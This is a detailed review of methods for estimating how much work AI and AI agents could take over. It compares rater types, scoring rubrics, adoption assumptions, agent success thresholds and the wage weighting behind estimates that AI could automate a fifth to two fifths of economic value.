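The survey asked workers how much collaboration with an AI system "would be needed to complete this task effectively", but Shao and colleagues present the answers as the amount of involvement that workers want. A clerk who would gladly give up reconciliations but does not trust the software could well have answered H4. The gap between workers' and experts' ratings therefore reflects different opinions of AI as well as a wish to stay involved.

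Workers also rated, on a five-point scale, how much they wanted an AI system to do each task for them completely. The average rating was above the midpoint for 46.1% of tasks, but in arts, design and media the share was only 17.1%. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. Across all tasks, workers' wish for automation correlated only weakly (0.17) with experts' view of what agents could do. Workers' wishes may affect how quickly firms adopt agents, but they are a poor guide to how much of the work agents can do.

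### Scoring verbs, objects and contexts

Arquié, Duthoit and Subileau (2026), in *The Next Automation Frontier*, use fixed rules in place of raters. The method comes from the Observatoire des Emplois Menacés et Émergents (OEM), a French observatory of threatened and emerging jobs, which developed it further with the credit insurer Coface. It works as follows:

1. Split each O\*NET task into elementary actions, each with a verb, an object and a context, such as "summarize / text / confidential".
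2. Give each verb a base score. Calculating, extracting, summarising and translating score well, while inferring, designing and solving score lower.
3. Adjust the score for the object. Data, text and numbers raise it, and anything sensitive or strategic lowers it.
4. Adjust it again for the context. "Digital" raises the score and "confidential" lowers it.
5. Combine the actions into a score for the task, and the tasks into a score for the occupation, weighted by importance, relevance and frequency.

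The bank reconciliation might contain the actions "compare / bank records / digital" and "resolve / discrepancies / confidential". The first would probably score well at every step. The second would lose points for its verb and context, and because the rules penalise handling errors and exceptions, so the task would score somewhere in the middle. A rater using the delegation index would have to choose a single level for the whole task, and would probably choose L2 because of the discrepancies.

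Applying the rules twice always gives the same answer, which is an advantage over language models whose ratings change with the wording of the request. But the researchers chose the bonuses and penalties based on their own view of AI's limits, so the scores can be consistent and still wrong. The bonuses and penalties also mix what AI can do with what it is allowed to do. For example, patient care receives a near-total penalty in every scenario, partly because of physical requirements and partly because of responsibility and regulation.

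The rules change with the technology, so Arquié and colleagues score the tasks again in five scenarios:

- Copilot: people use language models as tools on request, and check and combine the results themselves.
- Special Agent: agents built on current language models carry out whole workflows with software tools, and people supervise them at checkpoints. This requires better engineering but no breakthrough.
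- Conductor: agents can also remember the full history of their past interactions, and people deal only with real exceptions.
- Prometheus Bound: agents are mature and robots have improved, but AI still cannot reason reliably about cause and effect.
- Superhuman: AI outperforms people in every kind of cognitive work.

Prometheus Bound and Superhuman are alternative futures that could follow Conductor. The rules differ between scenarios. For example, they heavily penalise coordinating several subtasks under Copilot, because a language model alone cannot do it, but penalise it much less under Special Agent.

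The report's main result is that 14 to 19% of the workforce's task content could be automated in the Special Agent scenario, depending on the country. This estimate covers twelve countries and weights occupations by employment. In the same scenario, 120 of the 923 occupations score above 30%, which Arquié and colleagues treat as a sign of deep change in an occupation but not of its disappearance. Another 136, mostly physical jobs such as metal pouring (0.1%), score below 5%.

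Work with digital information scores highest, followed by work involving people and then work with physical materials. Needing specialist knowledge does little to lower a job's score, but handling varied cases does lower it. Mental health counsellors score only 8.2%, which Arquié and colleagues attribute to how much their clients' situations differ.

For the United States, the Special Agent figure is 17%, about a third of the 51.9% that the delegation index puts at L2 or above. Both measures concern agents and start from O\*NET tasks. The index counts L2 tasks in full, while the French scores are partial, but this probably explains only a small part of the gap. Counting only the share of each task that an agent could take over lowered the index's world figure modestly, from 35.2% to 29.5%.

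A more likely explanation is that Arquié and colleagues have a lower opinion of what AI can do. They hold, for example, that models trained to predict the next word do not really plan. By October 2026, publicly available agents could do jobs alone that would take a person several hours, so the 14 to 19% figure may well be too low for the technology at the end of 2026.

### A score that includes adoption

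Gupta and Kumar build adoption into their score, which they call Agentic Task Exposure (ATE). As a formula, an occupation's score is a sum over its tasks:

ATE = Σ (w × CAP × COV × V)

Here w is the task's weight, CAP is AI's capability, COV is workflow coverage (how far an agent can get without handing the task back) and V is adoption in a given region and year. Each factor lies between 0 and 1. Gupta and Kumar estimate capability mainly from benchmark results for the abilities the occupation needs.

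Coverage starts at 1 and falls when a task statement contains certain keywords. Words that suggest personal contact, such as "negotiate", reduce it by 25%, those that suggest legal or professional accountability by 30%, physical presence by 40%, and handling crises or exceptions by 20%. Negotiating the terms of a sale has a coverage of 0.75. Reconciling bank records contains none of the keywords, so its coverage stays at 1, the same as for a task an agent could do entirely alone.

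These penalties are mild for a measure of autonomy. A task that requires physical presence keeps 60% of its coverage, though a software agent could not complete it at all. The keywords also miss many relevant tasks, such as "sentence defendants in criminal cases", which is one reason judges are among the highest scorers. When Gupta and Kumar tried a broader set of phrases, the share of tasks with a penalty rose from 14% to 25%.

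The adoption factor follows an S-shaped curve:

V = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (year − midpoint)))

The ceiling is the highest level adoption will reach, k is how fast adoption grows, and the midpoint is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling. Gupta and Kumar set all three by judgement, with some guidance from surveys and other data. The table gives their assumptions, the resulting value of V, and the share of the 236 occupations that pass the moderate-risk cut-off of 0.35.

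| Region | Ceiling | k | Midpoint | V in 2030 | Occupations at moderate risk in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 0.92 | 0.85 | 2024.25 | 0.91 | 93.2% |
| Seattle, Austin and Boston | 0.85 | 0.62 | 2025.0 | 0.81 | 60.2% |
| New York | 0.78 | 0.48 | 2025.75 | 0.69 | 2.5% |

Capability and coverage are the same everywhere, so the whole difference between San Francisco's 93.2% and New York's 2.5% comes from the assumptions about adoption. Many occupations have similar scores, so a small change in V can move a large number of them across the cut-off. Bookkeeping clerks, for example, score 0.41 in San Francisco in 2027 but would score about 0.25 with New York's value of V for that year.

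Gupta and Kumar tested slower growth, with k at 0.40 for San Francisco and correspondingly lower values elsewhere. The shares for 2030 fell to 69.9% in San Francisco, 3.4% in Seattle, Austin and Boston, and zero in New York. The growth rate they found in job advertisement data was 0.13, far below their slowest case, although they say the range they tested includes it. With k at 0.13 and everything else unchanged, the formula gives San Francisco a V of 0.62 in 2030. The highest-scoring occupations would then reach only about 0.32, so none would be at moderate risk.

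The value of 0.13 is uncertain, because the advertisements are for workers with AI skills, which is not the same as firms using agents, and the curve fits the data poorly. But changing this one assumption changes the result from 93.2% to zero, so the forecast is better read as an illustration of what fast adoption would mean.

No occupation is high-risk, for a similar reason. The top score of 0.47 in San Francisco implies a combined capability and coverage score of about 0.51. Even if every firm adopted agents (V = 1), that occupation would remain below the high-risk cut-off of 0.65. In this model, faster adoption could not make any occupation high-risk unless AI became more capable or its coverage improved.

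### Measuring autonomy from agents' success rates

All the scales so far depend on somebody's judgement of what agents can do. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, instead use records of what agents did when they attempted benchmark tasks, which are standard tests of AI systems. They group an agent's individual actions, such as clicks, into meaningful steps, such as adjusting the fonts in a set of slides. The number of the smallest such steps is the task's complexity. An agent's autonomy is then the highest complexity at which its success rate meets a chosen threshold:

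Autonomy = max {k such that SR(k) ≥ H}

Here, k is the number of steps, SR(k) is the success rate for tasks with k steps, and H is the threshold. The table below shows how the choice of H affects the result, using invented figures for an agent and an office whose work it might do.

| Steps in the task | Agent's success rate | Share of the office's working time | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 10% | 10% |
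| 2 | 93% | 15% | 25% |
| 3 | 87% | 20% | 45% |
| 4 | 82% | 20% | 65% |
| 5 | 70% | 20% | 85% |
| 6 | 55% | 15% | 100% |

For the same agent and the same work, the results depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 90%, the agent's autonomy level is 2, and tasks within its reach make up 25% of the office's time. At 80%, the level is 4 and the share is 65%. At 50%, the agent could supposedly do everything.

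Suppose the bank reconciliation has five steps: download the statement, match the entries, trace the differences, post the corrections and write up the result. The agent in the table can do it autonomously if a 70% success rate is good enough, but not if the firm requires 80%. Even at 80%, a firm that reconciles its accounts every month should expect two or three faulty reconciliations a year, without knowing which ones. A sensible threshold therefore depends on how much harm an error would do and how easily somebody would notice it. A firm can accept a much higher failure rate for first drafts of advertisements than for its accounts.

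Wang and colleagues found that success rates fell sharply as tasks became more complex, even in software engineering, one of the fields where agents did best. In most other fields, they had little data on tasks with more than six steps. They suggest that users choose a minimum success rate and split up any task too complex for an agent to reach it. In their example, an agent falls short of 80% on implementing a reinforcement learning algorithm, so the user gives it smaller pieces of the program to write.

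Splitting a task into parts does not by itself make the result more reliable. If an agent has a 95% chance of getting each of four independent parts right, it has an 81% chance of getting all four right. The user can make the result more reliable by checking each part before the agent begins the next. On the delegation index, that makes the task L2, since a person has to review the work along the way.

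The formula can also overstate autonomy, because it takes the highest complexity level the agent passes and ignores any failures below it. An agent that succeeded at six-step tasks but failed at two-step ones would still have an autonomy level of 6. This can matter in practice, since Wang and colleagues report that agents had particular trouble with some simpler tasks that involve finding information or coordinating with other people. A safer formula would also require the agent to pass every lower level.

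To turn a measured autonomy level into a share of an economy's work, researchers would need to know how many steps each O\*NET task involves and how often agents succeed at tasks of that kind. Wang and colleagues have such data only for benchmark tasks, which lean heavily towards programming.

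## Who rates the tasks, and how far the ratings agree

Success rates for AI agents cover only a small part of the O\*NET task list, so most exposure estimates still depend on judgements of each task. Researchers have rated tasks using hired annotators, workers in the occupation, language models and fixed rules. These methods use different information and produce different errors, and even raters of the same kind can disagree widely.

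### Four kinds of rater

*GPTs are GPTs* took its human ratings from its authors and from hired annotators who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models. These raters knew what the models could do but were unfamiliar with most of the jobs. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that the group was not occupationally diverse, and that the annotators mostly rated work activities without seeing which occupations the activities belonged to. They say good labels would require people who do each job or know it in depth.

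The human raters and GPT-4 agreed on 80.8% of tasks when judging direct exposure (E1), meaning whether an LLM alone could halve the time a task takes. Each put only about 15% of tasks in E1, so they would have agreed about 75% of the time by labelling at random at that rate. The correlation between their E1 labels was just 0.22. They agreed more on whether an LLM could halve the time with or without extra software, where the correlation was 0.65.

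Workers know what a task statement leaves out, such as how often a bank reconciliation involves a phone call to a supplier. But they may know little about AI, and they have a stake in the ratings. Surveying them is also expensive. Shao and colleagues needed 1,500 workers to cover less than 5% of the tasks in O\*NET.

Language models can rate the whole list cheaply. For *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026) paid less than $100 to have three models rate 23,850 combinations of task and work activity. They describe the models' knowledge as broad but shallow, because a model is trained on text about every occupation but has never done the work. They also warn that models tend to overrate the difficulty of a task when the occupation is prestigious. A model might, for example, overrate the difficulty of simple tasks such as a surgeon dictating notes or a professor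 entering grades.

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga let the models read one another's reasoning before settling on a label. In three trial runs on 420 tasks, average agreement rose from 75% before this step to 91% after it. This made the procedure more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate, because one model's reasoning can lead the others to the same mistake.

Fixed rules, such as the French observatory's scores for verbs or Gupta and Kumar's keywords, are repeatable but cover only what their designers thought of. Even so, Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga correctly predicted GPT-4's 2023 labels for 81% of tasks by assuming that tasks involving the physical world had no exposure and that all others had some, although language models had decided which tasks were physical. Much of the agreement between raters may therefore come from the easy step of telling desk work from manual work.

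### Do models measure exposure or report their beliefs?

A model given only a rubric and a task statement has to rely on what it learned in training. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) argue that such a label reflects the model's prior assumptions about AI and a type of work, which may predate the AI systems in question. The label also comes with no evidence that anyone could check, they object. Labels can also be unstable, and more than 20% changed when Mouchel and colleagues raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0 to 1.

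Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the 2023 rubric and the same tasks to newer models. Average exposure differed between models by a factor of 3.6, and agreement was as low as 57%. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* gives the range as 14% to 51% of the average job's tasks. One model rated 3% of occupations high-risk and another 51%. Claude 4.5 rated accountants highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower. Yin and colleagues call the approach circular because it uses a technology to measure its own reach.

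Models sometimes agree more closely than this. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rated 17,951 O\*NET tasks using a different rubric, on reinforcement learning (training an AI system by trial and error). The average occupation scored 29.0 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, 29.3 with GPT-5.6 Luna and 33.1 with GLM-5.3. Across occupations, the Gemini and GPT scores correlated at 0.97.

The rubric therefore probably matters as much as the choice of model. Under the 2023 version, a newer model has to picture both an early chatbot and software that has not been built. Close agreement between models does not resolve the objection about prior beliefs, because models trained on much the same text may share the same misconceptions about a job.

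### Rating tasks from evidence

Mouchel and colleagues propose giving the model evidence to base its label on. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Collect more than 34,000 news articles from 2025 and early 2026, which report on real uses and failures of AI, and 19,000 abstracts of research on AI and work.
2. For each task, search this collection for the most relevant passages, using the description of the occupation as well as the task statement.
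3. Add O\*NET survey data on the occupation's working conditions, such as how much face-to-face contact it involves and how exact the work must be.
4. Ask a model to choose a label from E0 to E3 and explain it. They used three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so that others can repeat the ratings.

They also updated the rubric, so that the imagined worker has a 2026 agent that can browse the web and use ordinary office software.

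Far fewer tasks than in GPT-4's 2023 labels fell into the categories that need extra software or image capabilities. A much larger share had no exposure, even though AI had improved. Mouchel and colleagues attribute this to the evidence and the working conditions, which made the models less likely to label physical and face-to-face work as exposed. The labels also became more stable, with fewer than 1.6% changing with the models' temperature setting.

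To test whether the new labels were better, they looked at tasks for which a model chose a different label with evidence than without it. Two other language models, used as judges, mostly picked the evidence-based label. But these judges were also given the explanations, and an explanation that draws on real sources may look more convincing even if the label is wrong. Five people then judged 200 of the cases from the labels alone. The majority chose the evidence-based label in 70.1% of cases and the other in 24.3%. All five were authors or members of the research group, and their agreement was only moderate (kappa = 0.36).

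The evidence also raised the correlation between occupation scores and recorded use of Claude by 3.5% to 9.2%, depending on the model. This is weak support because use is not the same as exposure. News coverage is also uneven, so a model may label a trade as one AI cannot help with only because no journalist has written about it. The clearest gain is that critics can read the passages behind a label and dispute them.

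### How far the choices move the index

In November 2026, the same three researchers published *Who Counts as Exposed?*, which varies the steps in building such an index one at a time. Seven open-weight models rated every task, with and without the evidence, working conditions and reasoning instructions. The researchers combined the ratings either by taking a simple average or by calibration, their term for choosing weights to fit recorded use of Claude. They also varied the credit for tasks that need extra software. They counted workers as exposed if their occupation scored above 0.5, and did not vary this threshold.

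When tasks that need extra software count as half exposed, GPT-4's 2023 labels put 36.2 million US workers (27.7%) above the threshold. The better-known figure of 19% is lower, probably because it relies on the human ratings. Without evidence or calibration, the seven newer models put 69.0 million workers above the threshold. Calibration alone reduced this to 49.9 million, evidence alone to 39.0 million, and both together to 30.1 million. An agency planning retraining could therefore get an estimate more than twice as high from the same models, tasks and threshold, depending on whether it used evidence and calibration.

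Scores also depend on which model rates the tasks. Even with the same evidence, the average task score ranged from 0.205 for Qwen3 to 0.369 for the highest-scoring model. Calibration against recorded use gave Qwen3 about half of the weight and two other models none. Only 7.6% of the tasks had any recorded use that counted, so models with low scores fit the data better. Calibration therefore shifts the index from measuring what AI could do towards measuring what one company's customers do with it.

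The next table shows how many million workers are above the threshold as the credit for extra software changes.

| Credit for tasks that need extra software or images | GPT-4's labels from 2023 | Seven models with evidence | Seven models with evidence and calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| One quarter | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| Half | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Three quarters | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
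| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

In the newer indices, six of the seven models put more tasks in E1 than GPT-4 did in the 2023 labels, but they put only 12% to 24% of tasks in the categories that need extra software or images, compared with GPT-4's 41.4%. Whether the re-rating raised or lowered exposure therefore depends on how much unbuilt software should count.

The ranking of occupations is steadier. With half credit, the calibrated index has a rank correlation of 0.92 with the 2023 labels, although this falls to 0.54 if only direct exposure counts. Some occupations' scores still changed a lot. Paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86, and court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, which is hard to reconcile with how well software can now transcribe speech. Exposure also shifted towards better-paid work. The share of workers above the threshold fell from 4.7% to 0.5% among the lowest-paid fifth and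 rose from 34.2% to 38.4% among the highest-paid fifth.

These results somewhat weaken the case for giving the models evidence. One test checked whether the scores ranked non-physical tasks above physical ones, as classified by other researchers. For a randomly chosen pair with one task of each kind, the simple average of the seven models' scores gave the right order 91.5% of the time without evidence and 88.5% with it. Evidence also did not help the models identify the tasks for which people use Claude, though it brought the average scores of occupations closer to recorded use. It mainly lowered the scores. If prior beliefs were distorting the order of the tasks, evidence should have improved it. But the models had 14 to 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and a stronger model might make better use of the evidence.

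### Where exposure measures agree

In 2026, Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab compared seven leading exposure measures. They found that the measures agreed least on the most exposed occupations, as Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga report. This is awkward for policy, because those are the occupations a retraining programme would try to find.

Two measures can disagree completely about how to rank the most exposed occupations and still have a high overall correlation. Suppose both give ten manual jobs a score of 0.1 and score ten office jobs at even intervals from 0.7 to 0.9, but in opposite orders. The correlation across all twenty jobs is about 0.97.

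*Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) presents an index of how far AI can augment work and compares it with established measures across 207 occupations. The index correlates at 0.79 with the ability-based scores of Felten and colleagues and at 0.76 with the human β scores from 2023, but at only 0.21 with α, which counts direct exposure alone. In a statistical analysis of eleven indices, a single dimension, roughly the relevance of AI to mental work, accounted for 62% of the variation between them. Several of the eleven are variants of the same measure, which makes them look more alike than independent measures would.

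Agreement is much worse between measures from different periods. Lund and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Frank and colleagues found weak and sometimes negative correlations among exposure scores from a decade of research. The index in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025), which also uses AI ratings, correlates negatively with Webb's robot and software scores and with three AI measures from before the LLM era. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) finds that some of the older measures rank engineering or low-skilled manual work as most exposed. Much of this is hardly a disagreement, because an index based on robot patents and an index of exposure to chatbots cover different technologies.

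Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga offer another explanation for the disagreements, arguing that most measures combine three questions in one number: how much reasoning a task takes, how much physical work it involves, and whether law or professional rules restrict the use of AI. Two raters might agree that AI can draft a prescription but disagree on whether the need for a doctor's signature should lower the score. Rating the three questions separately would expose that difference. But it would not remove all disagreement, since the models that Yin and colleagues tested gave widely different ratings even with the same rubric.

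### Scores from 2023 in the policy work of 2026

In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund and colleagues trace how academic, industry and government studies published between 2024 and 2026 reused the scores from *GPTs are GPTs*. The original researchers clearly stated the limits of their ratings, but later work often leaves those limits out.

The most obvious limit of these ratings is their age. A score that was accurate in 2023 could be badly wrong by now, even for a job that has not changed, because AI has improved. Lund and colleagues find that the best models of 2026 score 26% higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. The index has no natural zero, so this percentage does not translate into an amount of work. The Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects, is a clearer illustration. When it launched in October 2025, the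 best agent completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Jobs change, and so does the list of tasks. Lund and colleagues count twelve quarterly updates to O\*NET since 2023, which added and dropped tasks and revised the ratings of others. A score based on the old list cannot include work that AI has created, such as checking an agent's output.

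The scores are also harder to use outside the United States, because O\*NET describes American workplaces in English. Researchers elsewhere must first match its occupations to their own country's classification. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard had to restrict a study of chatbot use to occupations with a clean match. In the United Kingdom, Serôdio had to assume that matched occupations were equivalent. Some work has no match, such as that of data workers, often in poorer countries, who prepare the material used to train AI models. O\*NET has no separate category for them.

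The scores also depend on the assumption that a job is the sum of its listed tasks. Eloundou and colleagues wrote that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if this is not a valid description of most work. A task list leaves out coordination, tacit knowledge and relationships. According to Lund and colleagues, ratings from the models that Yin and colleagues compared differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work. The ratings are therefore least reliable for these jobs, which task lists probably also describe least well.

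These limits add up. An estimate for Danish supervisors in 2026 would combine an outdated view of AI, an American description of the job and a poor list of what supervisors do. Lund and colleagues survey four groups of remedies:

- Dynamic measures rate current AI systems or test them directly. Dominski and Lee, for example, rate occupations against five stages of AI capability, from narrow machine learning to agents.
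- Ensembles combine several exposure measures, so that the result depends less on the flaws of any one.
- Extensions of the task framework add information about how tasks fit together. Demirer and colleagues model work as a chain of steps, in which AI takes over neighbouring steps and firms regroup the rest into new jobs.
- Worker-centred measures add what workers want from AI, or how easily they could find other work.

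A later version of the survey adds a fifth group, data on the adoption and use of AI.

Only dynamic measures deal directly with the age of the scores. An ensemble that includes the 2023 scores is still partly out of date. None of these approaches automatically makes American scores valid in other countries, so Lund and colleagues recommend checking scores against local conditions before using them.

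Running the old rubric again with a newer model is not a reliable fix either, because higher scores could mean that AI has improved or that the new model gives higher scores for the same capabilities. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga face this problem when they compare their results with those of 2023, and say that separating the two effects would require rating the tasks again against the capabilities of older AI. The same model would rate each task twice, once for the AI of 2023 and once for the AI of 2026. A full set of ratings costs less than $100, so cost is no reason to keep using the old ones.

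## The estimate that AI could automate about a fifth of work by value

To turn a full set of task labels into a share of the economy's work, researchers have to decide how much each task counts within its occupation and how much each occupation counts within the economy. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) used ratings from *GPTs are GPTs* to estimate that AI could automate tasks worth about 20% of the US economy. Arnon used the same ratings and estimated 40% in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a study for the Penn Wharton Budget Model at the University of Pennsylvania.

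### Adding up the labels

Nearly every estimate of this kind has the same form:

Exposed share = Σᵢ Wᵢ × (Σₖ sᵢₖ × aₖ)

Here aₖ is the label of task k, usually a number between 0 and 1. The weight sᵢₖ is the task's share of occupation i, and Wᵢ is the occupation's share of the economy. Each set of weights adds up to 1. The sum in brackets is the occupation's score, and the outer sum averages the scores over the economy.

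The simplest way to set s is to count tasks, so each of a bookkeeping clerk's 28 tasks makes up 1/28 of the job. Working time is a better measure, because a clerk may spend hours a day posting entries and a few minutes taking cheques to the bank. For W, researchers use either the number of workers or the wage bill, which is the number of workers multiplied by their average pay.

Suppose an economy has two occupations. Occupation A has a score of 0.65 and one worker, who earns 60. Occupation B has a score of 0.05 and four workers, who earn 35 each.

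- By headcount, exposure is (1 × 0.65 + 4 × 0.05) ÷ 5 = 17%.
- By wage bill, it is (60 × 0.65 + 140 × 0.05) ÷ 200 = 23%.

The wage-bill figure is higher than the headcount figure because the exposed worker earns more than the others. If A paid less than B, the wage-bill figure would be the lower of the two.

The score of 0.65 depends on a weight too. Suppose occupation A consists of four tasks, of which AI can do two, and those two take up 65% of the worker's time. Counting tasks instead of time would give A a score of 0.5. Other studies count whole jobs and treat a job as exposed if at least half of it is. Occupation A passes that test and B fails it, so one worker in five has an exposed job. The same two occupations can therefore produce six different figures:

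| Method | By headcount | By wage bill |
|---|---|---|
| Count A's tasks equally | 14% | 18.5% |
| Weight A's tasks by time | 17% | 23% |
| Count whole jobs that are at least half exposed by time | 20% | 30% |

### From survey answers to working time

O\*NET does not record how long tasks take, but it does ask workers how often they do them. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, turn the answers into time shares. Their method has four steps:

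1. Find the proportion of workers in the occupation who do the task at all.
2. Convert the frequency those workers chose into a number of times per year. O\*NET offers seven categories, from yearly or less to hourly or more, and Bouquet and Sheffi set them at 1, 4, 24, 104, 260, 780 and 2,080.
3. Average over everyone in the occupation, counting zero for people who never do the task.
4. Divide by the total for all the occupation's tasks, so that the shares add up to 1.

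For example, suppose 80% of clerks post entries, half of them daily (260 times a year) and half hourly (2,080 times a year). The average clerk then posts entries 0.8 × (0.5 × 260 + 0.5 × 2,080) = 936 times a year. If the averages for all the clerks' tasks add up to 9,360, posting entries makes up 10% of the job.

This is a share of working time only if every task takes equally long, and that assumption is the method's main weakness. Suppose a clerk works an eight-hour day, answers the telephone once an hour for three minutes, and does one two-hour reconciliation. Telephone calls make up eight ninths of these two tasks by frequency but one sixth by time.

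Bouquet and Sheffi tested the assumption by supposing that nonroutine tasks take longer than routine ones. If they take twice as long, the original shares still explain 86% of the variation in the adjusted shares. If they take five times as long, the original shares explain 56%. Bouquet and Sheffi consider a difference of more than ten to one unlikely, but the telephone call and the reconciliation differ by forty to one, and neither is unusual in an office. The test also applies the same multiplier to all nonroutine tasks, so it cannot detect errors caused by differences among them.

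The conversion of task frequencies into times per year also matters. The shares barely changed when Bouquet and Sheffi reduced the ratio between the highest and lowest frequency from 2,080 to 100. A version that assumed people work 365 days a year matched the original less closely, although the order of tasks stayed much the same.

Even rough time shares are better than counting tasks, because work is concentrated in relatively few tasks. The three most frequent tasks account for about 31% of the average occupation. Across the economy, the top 1% of tasks, 85 out of 8,491, account for 22.6% of the wage bill. A wrong label on one of these matters far more than one on a typical task, so researchers with little money for human raters should have people check those 85 first.

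Bouquet and Sheffi then applied their weights to GPT-4's 2023 labels. Their data cover the equivalent of 84 million full-time workers, which leaves out a large part of the US workforce.

| Label | Share of labour | Share of wage bill |
|---|---|---|
| E0 (no exposure) | 42.9% | 33.6% |
| E1 (an LLM alone halves the time) | 15.0% | 15.1% |
| E2 (extra software is needed) | 42.0% | 51.2% |

Weighting by wages instead of labour hardly changes E1, which is largely routine office work, but it adds nine percentage points to E2, which is mostly well-paid analytical and managerial tasks. The β score gives E2 half credit, so it rises from 36% to 41%, while α stays at 15%. Using β instead of α therefore changes the result far more than weighting by wages does.

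### Why wages stand in for value added

To estimate how much AI could raise output, economists need to weight activities by their monetary value. This follows from Hulten's theorem, a version of which Acemoglu uses. Under the theorem, a small cost saving in one activity raises the productivity of the whole economy in proportion to that activity's share of output. If an activity accounts for 5% of output by value and becomes 10% cheaper, productivity rises by about 0.5%, regardless of how many people do the work.

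National accounts record value added by industry, not by task. Wage data are available for every occupation, and in a competitive market an employer pays roughly what an extra hour of work adds to output. Researchers therefore use an occupation's share of all wages in place of its share of value added.

The substitution needs a further assumption, because value added also includes the income of the owners of buildings, machines and software. Arnon, following Acemoglu, assumes that the exposed share of GDP equals the exposed share of labour income. That holds only if labour receives the same proportion of value added in exposed and unexposed work. Suppose exposed tasks pay 20 in wages and earn owners 20, while all other tasks pay 80 in wages and earn owners 40. Exposed tasks then account for 20% of wages but 25% of value added.

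The data also do not show how pay varies within a job. Bouquet and Sheffi divide an occupation's wages among its tasks in proportion to their shares of the work, and they warn that the result does not measure what each task is worth. An hour a lawyer spends filing counts at the lawyer's rate, although a firm could pay someone much less to do it. If AI is best at the simpler parts of well-paid jobs, wage-bill estimates overstate the value of the exposed work.

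Finally, AI can change the weights. If it became so good at bookkeeping that clerks' pay halved, bookkeeping would count for less in the next estimate, and the exposed share of the economy would fall. Comparisons over time are safer if they keep the weights of one base year and change only the labels.

### Where the fifth comes from

Acemoglu's estimate, which circulated in 2024 before the journal published it in 2025, does not use the E0 to E3 labels. Eloundou and colleagues also produced a second set, T0 to T4, which records how much of a task AI could complete at high quality. They gave these labels evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1 to make comparisons easier. Arnon sets out how each study turned the labels into numbers:

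| | T0 | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | Exposed share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much of the task AI could do | None | Less than half | 50–90% | 90–99% | All | |
| Original scores | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 38% |
| Acemoglu | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 20% |
| Arnon | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 1 | 40% |
| Arnon, broader version | 0 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 1 | 48% |

According to Arnon, Acemoglu wanted to count tasks that AI could do more than half of. He took the score of 0.5 for T2 to mean that AI could do exactly 50% of a task, so he left T2 out. But T2 covers tasks that AI could do between 50% and 90% of, so leaving it out raises the threshold from half of a task to nine tenths. Acemoglu also counted T3 tasks at 75%, although AI could do 90% to 99% of each one.

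The four totals in the table are consistent with about 27% of labour income going to T3 tasks, 20% to T2, a third to T1 and almost nothing to T4. On those shares, including T2 at a weight of 0.7 adds about 14 points to Acemoglu's 20%, and raising the weight of T3 from 0.75 to 0.95 adds about 5 more. Roughly three quarters of the gap between 20% and 40% therefore comes from the threshold, and most of the rest from the weight on T3. These figures are approximate because the totals are rounded, but Arnon's breakdown by employment is similar, with more than a quarter of employment in the 90–99% category and only about 1% in the top category.

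Arnon is right about what the labels mean. Requiring that AI can do nine tenths of a task is still a reasonable test of automation, and arguably a better one than requiring half, since a person who has to do 40% of a task is still very much involved. With the nine-tenths threshold and Arnon's weight for T3, the exposed share would be about 26%. The ratings therefore support an exposed share of a fifth to a quarter for tasks that AI could do almost entirely, and about 40% for tasks that it could do at least half of.

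Both estimates rest on the 2023 ratings of language models, so they exclude agents that can open the accounting system, trace a discrepancy and post the correction. If AI has since improved enough to move every T2 task to T3, Acemoglu's scoring would give about 35%. Some T1 tasks have probably moved up too, so the estimate of a fifth is best treated as a figure for the AI of 2023.

The weights within occupations are also crude. Arnon takes a simple average over each occupation's tasks, so the 40% figure reflects wage differences between occupations but not how workers divide their time among tasks.

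Weighting by wages raises the total only moderately because the highest earners, who receive a large share of all wages, have low exposure. Exposure generally rises with pay until somewhere between the 80th and 90th percentiles of earnings, where AI could do about half the work. It then drops sharply among the highest earners, who include executives, athletes and medical specialists. Average exposure by occupation ranges from 2.6% in building and grounds cleaning to 75.5% in office and administrative support.

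### Estimates for AI agents

Two of the studies that rate tasks for agents weight occupations by employment, so neither directly updates the estimate of a fifth of work by value. The French estimate is that agents could automate 14 to 19% of the workforce's task content. The delegation index by Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño puts 51.9% of US work at partial delegation (L2) or above.

The index has no level that matches Acemoglu's threshold, because partial delegation (L2) could mean well under nine tenths of a task, while full delegation (L3) means all of it. The share of work worldwide that agents could do almost entirely must therefore be between 2.5% (L3) and 35.2% (L2 or above).

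Weighting by wages would probably raise the figure for L2 and above. Managers have 81.8% of their work at those levels and professionals 69.9%, compared with 12.3% for elementary occupations such as cleaning and labouring. Weighting countries by GDP instead of employment would raise the world figure further, because the average is 48.7% in high-income countries and 22.5% in low-income ones.

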